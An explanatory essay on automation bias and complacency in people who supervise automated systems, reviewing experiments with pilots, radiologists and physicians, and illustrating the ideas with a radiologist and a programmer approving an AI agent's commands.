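# Automation bias, human oversight and the willingness to deploy AI systems

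## Supervising an automated system: the basic notions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. They note that the European Union's AI Act makes it a primary way of reducing risk. However, people who supervise an automated system tend to accept its wrong outputs instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Many people and organisations will nevertheless use an autonomous system only if a human can overrule it, so a human check might lead them to trust a system more than the check justifies.

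### Two supervisors

A radiologist reads chest scans and writes a report on each. Beside each scan, a program displays its suggestion, which might be a box around a suspicious spot or nothing at all. She has the same image as the program and is free to ignore its suggestion. The obvious danger is that she will follow it when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, count a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis among the immediate harms of relying too heavily on such systems.

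A programmer has told an AI agent to repair a failing piece of software. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands or editing files. Before some of these actions, the agent stops and displays a permission prompt, which is a request for the user's approval. A bad command could delete files or send private data out of the company. The programmer reads the command and approves it, and the agent continues. Mitchell and colleagues point out that he both wants the task finished and has to guard against the tool that is finishing it. The agent produces intermediate steps faster than he can review them, and users who approve many prompts in a row may stop reading them (later sections cover the data on this).

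The radiologist and the programmer are both supervisors. A supervisor is the person expected to notice and stop an automated system's errors, and may also be its user. The two cases differ in their form of oversight, which is the arrangement that determines what the supervisor sees, when they see it and what they can stop or undo. The radiologist sees the evidence and the suggestion together, before anyone has treated the patient. The programmer sees one command at a time, at moments the software determines, and if he approves a deletion he may not get the files back. A hospital could change its form of oversight without changing the program, for instance by hiding each suggestion until the radiologist has recorded her own reading.

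### What automation leaves people to do

The classic account of why these jobs go badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operators with the remaining tasks, which can be an arbitrary collection. The operators are mostly left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

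People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies from 1950, claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen the system run well for a long time won't be looking. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people copy down readings without taking them in.

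Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that the operator had been given "an impossible task". Plant owners install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, no person can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to say what standard the operator should judge by.

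Operators who mostly watch an automated system get little practice at running it by hand, which makes taking over harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out, but someone who has to act within seconds of a failure doesn't have that time. Takeovers also happen in abnormal conditions, so they require more skill than ordinary running does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training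 their operators.

The half-hour limit doesn't clearly carry over to the two cases above, because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, and the radiologist and the programmer both face a steady stream of decisions. Whether the argument about practice applies depends on the form of oversight. A radiologist who reads every scan herself keeps practising, but a programmer who approves commands and has stopped writing code does not. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony does apply to people who work with AI agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. The point about the impossible task seems the most durable part of the argument, because the task gets harder as systems improve.

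### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

How closely a supervisor checks a system depends partly on how far she trusts it. "Trust" can mean a feeling, a decision to depend on something, or the state of being at its mercy. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, separates these meanings and treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system to act. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it actually performs and keeps within its limits, whatever anyone thinks of it.

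Lee and See took the link between trust and reliance from a general model in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a programmer with a deadline may approve the commands of an agent he doesn't much trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice and concluded much the same, that ratings of trust or confidence may not show whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong.

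Calibration is the match between how far someone trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular cases. Suppose the radiologist's program is right on 95% of adult scans and 70% of children's scans, and four scans in five are of adults. The program is then right 90% of the time overall. If she trusts it as a 90% system, her trust fits the average but is far too high for children's scans. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity because it attaches to the program as a whole rather than to the particular task. Resolution is their term for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 70% system about as much as a 95% one has poor resolution.

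### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from bad calibration come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without regard to what happens to the people who remain, which is roughly Bainbridge's complaint.

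Lee and See give examples of both kinds of operator failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process back to manual.

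False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000 and the alarm wrongly sounds in 5% of the harmless cases, operators will hear about 50 false alarms for each real fault. They will probably, and understandably, learn to ignore the alarm.

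From here on, "overreliance" replaces "misuse", because "misuse" of AI now usually suggests criminal use. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. As in Ibrahim and colleagues, the term refers to the act, whatever the person felt while doing it. The hurried programmer overrelies if he approves a harmful command, even if he has doubts about it.

### Counting both kinds of error

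An output is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it. For example, a supervisor might review 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and accept 88 of the right ones and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Output wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor accepts, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The supervisor also rejects 2 of the 90 right outputs, or about 2%. Many researchers call this second error underreliance; it is disuse at the level of a single decision. The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that the supervisor notices and stops. If all ten wrong outputs would have done harm, this supervisor's catch rate is 30%.

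A supervisor who misses seven errors in ten can still improve slightly on the system alone. If she corrects the three wrong outputs she rejects and spoils the two right ones she rejects, 91 cases in 100 end well, against 90 without her. She accepts 95% of the outputs of a system that is right 90% of the time, which looks like fairly good judgement until one counts the right and wrong outputs separately.

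If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* the overreliance rate and *b* the share of right outputs rejected, then on the same assumptions the share of cases that end well is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). Supervision improves on the system alone only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) is greater than *pb*. In the example, these are 0.03 and 0.02, so supervision helps slightly. If the system improves to 99% and the supervisor's behaviour doesn't change, her supervision makes the results worse. Out of 1,000 outputs, she catches 3 of the 10 errors but rejects 22 of the 990 right answers, so 971 cases end well, compared with 990 for the system alone.

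The value of supervision depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. If the supervisor can spot a wrong output but not repair it, only 88 cases in the first example end well. If she redoes the two rejected right ones correctly, 93 do. The programmer who refuses a harmless command may lose only a few minutes, whereas the radiologist who overrules a correct finding may send a sick patient home. Counting cases also treats all errors as equally serious. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a setting where their consequences differ greatly. There, a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Someone overseeing the system in that setting could reject many correct answers and still be worth having.

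Either rate alone is close to meaningless, because a person who rejects every output has an overreliance rate of zero. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about 13 measured overreliance directly and only about 8 measured underreliance, although some of the others used related measures.

The table also can't show whether the program influenced the supervisor, because she might have made the same mistake unaided. Many experimenters therefore now record a first judgement before they reveal the advice. Suppose the radiologist had recorded hers, and that on the ten wrong outputs her own reading was right five times. She kept that reading three times and gave it up twice. In the other five cases she had made the program's mistake by herself. The table would still show 7 out of 10, but she gave up a right answer in only 2 cases out of 5, and removing the program would have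 prevented two errors, not seven. This matters when comparing published figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which covers teams that answered questions with AI help, reports overreliance of 1.7%, but that is a share of the occasions on which a team was right to begin with, so it isn't comparable with the 70% above.

The table fits the programmer's case less well. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's output can be partly right, and that people may accept some of it and discard the rest over a long exchange. A single permission prompt does take a yes or no, but whether the command was "right" may only become clear ten commands later.

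Even where the table fits well, it leaves out why the supervisor is there. One extra case in a hundred is a small gain for the attention it takes from a radiologist, but the hospital might never have bought the program without her. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. That reason holds however well or badly the human does the job. Lee and See found three broad grounds for trusting a system: its performance, the way it works and the purpose its designers had in mind. A supervisor with a veto changes none of these, though she may improve the joint result by an amount that somebody would have to measure. What makes people accept a system, and does the same thing make it safe?

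## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing unflagged errors

Suppose the radiologist's program puts a box around a harmless shadow, and she orders a biopsy that she would not have ordered on her own reading. Psychologists call this an error of commission, in which a person acts on a system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. On another scan the program marks nothing, and she misses a tumour that she would have found without it. This is an error of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. The programmer can also make both errors, by approving a harmful command or by overlooking one because no permission prompt appeared.

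*Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, defines automation bias as the errors people make, both following wrong advice and missing unflagged problems, when they use a system's cues as a short cut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The difference matters for interpreting experiments, because experimenters can count the wrong outputs that people accept but have to infer that they took a short cut. A radiologist, for example, may over-rely on her program without taking a short cut, after a long and careful look at a difficult scan.

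### Flying with perfect gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

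The aid worked properly on 88 events. It gave no prompt on six others, and on the remaining six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Students obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, and one obeyed none.

The gap between 41% and 3% is hard to attribute to anything but the aid, because both groups had the same events on the same screen and differed only in whether they had it. The 3% understates how often students without the aid made mistakes. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing at all, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing. On the 88 ordinary events, students without the aid gave the correct response only about 82% of the time. The same scoring rule applied to both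 groups, so the gap between them stands. The 65% has no such comparison, because students without the aid had no advice to follow.

Pilots behaved much like the undergraduates who flew for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

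An earlier simulation did compare errors of commission with and without automation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Automation seems to have tripled the error rate, but a quarter of pilots would apparently have made the error without it.

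### Mammograms with invented suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the supposed system some credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

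Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a news report on the experiment, adds that inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings.

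The radiologists scored 80% when they saw a correct suggestion, not when they worked alone, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that these readers would have rated 70% correctly with no suggestions. Then correct suggestions raised their score by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the experiment, they would score about 62% overall, which is worse than without the program. If 5% were wrong, they would score about 77%, which is better. On these assumptions, the program lowers overall accuracy once more than about one suggestion in six is wrong.

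The experiment shows that wrong advice can lead experienced radiologists to abandon a correct answer. It can't be used to estimate how much harm a hospital should expect because, as Sánchez points out, the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings.

In two other experiments, radiologists read the same images with and without the AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations in both conditions. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These cancers are comparable to Skitka's unannounced events, and the drop is about the same size. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI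 errors in the test set.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examines the opposite mistake with scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) where none existed. Of the nine readers, the inexperienced ones rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 in both conditions for very experienced readers.

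Experience protected the most experienced aneurysm readers completely and the participants in Dratsch's experiment partly, but it may not help in every setting. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. One possible reason, closer to complacency, is that years of flying with good automation teach pilots not to expect trouble when the system gives no alert.

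### Doctors, radiographers and faulty AI advice

More recent trials use language models and working diagnostic software. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to automation bias when consulting AI is optional. According to Sánchez, the 44 participating physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases. One group could consult unmodified suggestions from a language model, while the other could consult suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that physicians be randomly assigned to the groups and that reviewers score the answers without knowing which advice each physician received.

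Physicians given faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology. Only half of the first group's cases came with faulty advice, so if it lowered scores only in those cases, the difference in them was about 23 points.

The trial's design doesn't support Patel's claims that exposure to AI caused the gap and that education is not the answer. Both groups had the AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, as Dratsch's did, and doesn't show how either group would have done without it. Every physician had also taken the course. Sánchez notes that without an untrained group, the trial shows only that training did not prevent the effect, and training may still have reduced it a good deal.

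In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 participants (54 students and 40 qualified radiographers) to decide whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an injury or other abnormality. They used a real AI system that had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which came from an Australian hospital. Participants first gave their own answer. They then saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI's output, and later its diagnosis with a confidence percentage, and could revise their answer after each.

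The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students assessed abnormal examinations. Participants' stated trust in the system fell during the study, which was appropriate because the system was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. However, recording a first answer may make the advice's influence look smaller than it is, because people can be reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to.

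*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines passages in a child's medical records and suggests whether the child is autistic. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without. The software was wrong on two of the study's eight cases. Participants were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

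Trainees scored 69% when the software was right and 0% when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians scored 56% when it was right and 67% when it was wrong. But the published percentages are consistent only if the trainees' 0% comes from four decisions and the trained clinicians' 67% from six. The trainees' four misses are worth following up, but four decisions are too few to measure how often trainees defer to the software. The trained clinicians' higher score with wrong advice is odd, and it illustrates how noisy results from such small groups are.

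Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a larger experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without any advice. Dratsch's and Qazi's results lack this comparison with unaided accuracy, so the study suggests that incorrect advice did harm in their experiments too, though not how much.

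### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Aviation Today reports several explanations from Skitka for automation bias. People tend to do whatever takes the least mental effort. They treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. They also feel less responsible for a job when they share it with a computer, much as people cheer less loudly in a group than alone.

Some evidence suggests that people follow advice to save effort. According to Liu and colleagues, people defer more as the advice becomes harder to verify. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that AI support cut the average time for double-reading an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers detected, fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. The readers might well have been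 saving effort, but they might also have been dismissing healthy images more efficiently. An earlier study found that readers took longer with AI, at 72 seconds compared with 63 without it.

Skitka's data fit the effort explanation only loosely. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, and reported trying just as hard. They were also no better at keeping the symbol on its target, so any attention the aid freed did not visibly go to tracking. In the NHS eye-tracking study, the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. If they had been looking less hard whenever the AI was on, their gaze should have changed on the other images too.

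The evidence on authority is more mixed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing an AI's output said that it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. In Skitka's experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. But the students as a group followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was about 94%.

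Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without checking evidence that was easy to reach, and strong automation bias, in which the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. Saving effort seems a natural explanation for the weak form, and deference to the system's authority for the strong one. This would also explain why, in research by Skitka that they describe, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when all the contrary data were in easy view, but only weakly when people had to look for them.

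The distinction is hard to apply when someone looks at a gauge but doesn't take in what it shows, because that person has neither skipped the check nor overruled its result. People can also follow a system against the evidence without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003, who acted on its classification of aircraft as threats although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three people.

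Advice from machines may not carry any special authority. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias is probably just how people take advice when they are unsure.

The evidence that shared responsibility explains these errors is a correlation and an inconclusive experiment. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 or higher. But they answered after the flights, and students who knew they had missed several events might well have described them afterwards as the computer's job. Skitka then tested 144 students either alone or in pairs, with a co-pilot to help with the monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds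 as the students who flew alone, which could mean that each person left the monitoring to the other. A simpler explanation is that the co-pilots were also given 75 multiplication problems to work through, which would have distracted them from the gauges.

### Is it a mistake to follow an adviser who is usually right?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still deny that anyone was biased. The aid in Skitka's experiment was right on 88 events out of 100, so a student who always obeyed it, and did nothing when it gave no prompt, would have scored 88. Students with the aid averaged 88.7, while those without it averaged 83.7, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them. Following the aid therefore looks like a sound policy for a student who wants a good score, even though it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

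A little arithmetic makes the objection stronger. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the radiologist's program is right with probability *r*, she is right on her own with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the program is the one that is right is

*r*(1 − *q*) / [*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)].

If the program is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, the program will be right in 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of their disagreements, so she should defer. Over 100 scans, they will disagree on 26, and the program will be right on 18 of those. An experimenter who examines only the ten scans on which the program was wrong will see her accept the wrong answer every time, giving up a correct answer of her own on eight of them. Her measured overreliance rate will be 100%, even though deferring was the best she could do with what she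 knew.

Contrary evidence matters because when *q* is close to 1, the formula gives a figure close to zero, however good the program is. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes erred, so a student who saw a gauge contradict the aid and still followed the aid made a mistake on any account of rationality. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and make contradicting evidence part of the definition of automation bias. Under their definition, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction does not show automation bias if nothing contradicted the instruction.

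The sceptic can reply that the students may never have looked at the gauge, and that not looking can be sensible too. Checking takes effort, and about one in 16 of the aid's instructions was wrong, so checking each one is worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than about 16 times as bad as the effort of checking. For an undergraduate in a laboratory, a wrong button press hardly matters. I don't think anyone can rule out this explanation for the students' behaviour, which is a real weakness of experiments in which errors have no consequences.

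Sensible deference is a much less convincing explanation for what the pilots did. Shutting down a healthy engine is a serious matter, and checking five indicators is quick. The pilots themselves said afterwards that nobody should act on the message alone, but they had done so.

The objection also depends on people deferring in proportion to how good the adviser is, which they often don't. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it would have done better by deferring to it more. Nobody measured why they didn't, but physicians in another trial followed bad advice and those in this one gained almost nothing from good advice, so it isn't clear that physicians weigh advice by its quality.

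An experiment can better separate bias from sensible deference if it measures how people do on the same cases without the system. It also helps to give people contrary evidence so clear that no reasonable degree of confidence in the system could outweigh it.

| Experiment | The system and its errors | Comparison for wrong advice | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Simulated aid; no prompt on 6 of 100 events, wrong instruction on 6 | Unaided group, for missed events only | Gauges and map known to be always right |
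| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI; wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms | Correct suggestions | An image that needs interpreting |
| Qazi and colleagues | Language model; errors inserted in 3 of 6 cases | Error-free suggestions | A written case that needs interpreting |
| Rainey and colleagues | Working AI; wrong on 9 of 21 examinations | Each participant's own first answer | X-rays that need interpreting |
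| Leroy and colleagues | Working AI; wrong on 2 of 8 cases | Other participants without the software | Records that need interpreting |

Only the flight experiment has both features, and only for errors of omission. Scoring methods can also fail to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, an answer counts as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

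Medical experiments rarely have the second feature, because a hospital would not need a radiologist if scans had an unmistakable reading. The experiments show that wrong advice changes what clinicians decide, and those with unaided readings show that it can make their decisions worse than they would have been alone. This does not mean the clinicians were unreasonable to consider the advice, since doing so may well improve results overall. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

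But the sceptic's defence covers the radiologist only as a user of the program, and she is also its supervisor. If she defers on all 26 disagreements, the pair gets 90 scans in 100 right, the same as the program alone, and her catch rate is zero. If she overrules it every time, the pair gets 80 right. She improves on the program only if most of her overrulings are correct. That requires some ability to tell the 8 disagreements on which she is right from the 18 on which she is wrong, and being the supervisor does not give her that ability.

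## Complacency: why people watch reliable systems poorly

The programmer's agent has worked without trouble for an hour, and he has begun answering email in another window. The agent then deletes a folder he needed, and he doesn't see the command scroll past. This is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than the likelihood and severity of its failures warrant. Unlike the pilots who deferred to a false fire warning and acted on it, the programmer was not misled by bad advice, because he never considered the command.

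Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart when someone misses a problem that the system did not flag. A radiologist who overlooks an unmarked tumour may have looked at the scan too briefly, which is complacency, or may have looked properly but taken the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing was there, which is closer to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead classify cases by the system's error, so that incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice exposes complacency. They study both at the system's first failure after a long run of correct behaviour, when an operator has the least reason to expect a failure.

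Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and it is natural to give less to a task that a machine seems to be handling. Complacent people don't check the underlying information often enough. People showing automation bias give the system's advice too much weight relative to that information, and may look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

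Their account also explains why the habit grows. A reliable system rarely fails, so when a supervisor skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong and she learns that skipping it was harmless. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. They also found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If so, we would expect people who only monitor to do it well.

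### Steady automation and other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had tested this earlier in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator, in four half-hour sessions. In the main set-up, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

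After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose routine kept changing. The constant groups included people whose routine was consistently poor, so it seems that automation doesn't have to be especially good for people to stop watching it. It may only have to behave the same way for long enough. People whose routine alternated kept getting new evidence that they couldn't take it for granted.

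When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's variability made no difference. They were therefore able to see the failures, and missed them in the main set-up because they were busy with other tasks. This fits the attention account closely, but it doesn't suggest an easy remedy, because people automate a task largely so that they can do something else. A programmer who had to give an agent undivided attention would have little reason to use it.

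### Errors that hardly ever occur

A supervisor with no other work still faces a second difficulty, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a fourfold increase in misses and adds that other researchers have found similar effects with displays as simple as a T among Ls.

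Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report, describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a batch where cancer was common. In North American screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have a cancer to find, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Reading in a clinic differs from reading in an experiment in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

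Some of these misses are slips made by people who have answered "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row and become quick at it. In some simple searches, the low-prevalence effect disappears if people can take back their last answer, but it persisted in experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the searcher's criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before answering "yes".

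A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a picture with a tool as in a picture without one. If half the pictures contain tools, a picture with the shape has about a 95% chance of containing one. If only one in 100 does, the chance is about 17%, and "no" is usually the right answer. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore miss a larger share of the tools as tools become rarer. This is a bad policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with tumours.

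None of these searches involved supervising a machine, but supervising a reliable system is much the same job, because the supervisor is looking for errors that become rarer as the system improves. People in the flight simulator monitored very well when they had no other task, but the automation there failed much more often than one time in 100 (even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight), and its failures were probably easier to see than a tool in a cluttered picture.

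The older vigilance studies, on which Bainbridge based her half-hour limit, used signals that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The programmer deals with both kinds of signal. A permission prompt stays on the screen until he answers it, but a command that runs without one may scroll away before he has read it.

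### People left out of the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure must then understand the situation well enough to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 by having people do a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. When the system failed, people who had left more of the work to it took longer to decide. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is going on and what it implies.

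The participants could still report basic facts about the situation but understood them less well, so a failure to look doesn't fully explain the delay. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who watch a machine make a decision don't have to fit the facts together themselves. Mitchell and colleagues see signs of this "out-of-the-loop" problem among programmers who supervise AI agents and say they feel distant from the code they have to review. Experienced developers also use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

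If passivity is the cause, the more a system does for people, the worse they should cope when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of work that a machine can take over. In a hospital, for example, a machine can flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through an infusion pump. A system counts as more automated if it handles later stages or does more within a stage.

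For each experiment, they computed a rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and each outcome. A positive correlation for performance means that people did better with more automation.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
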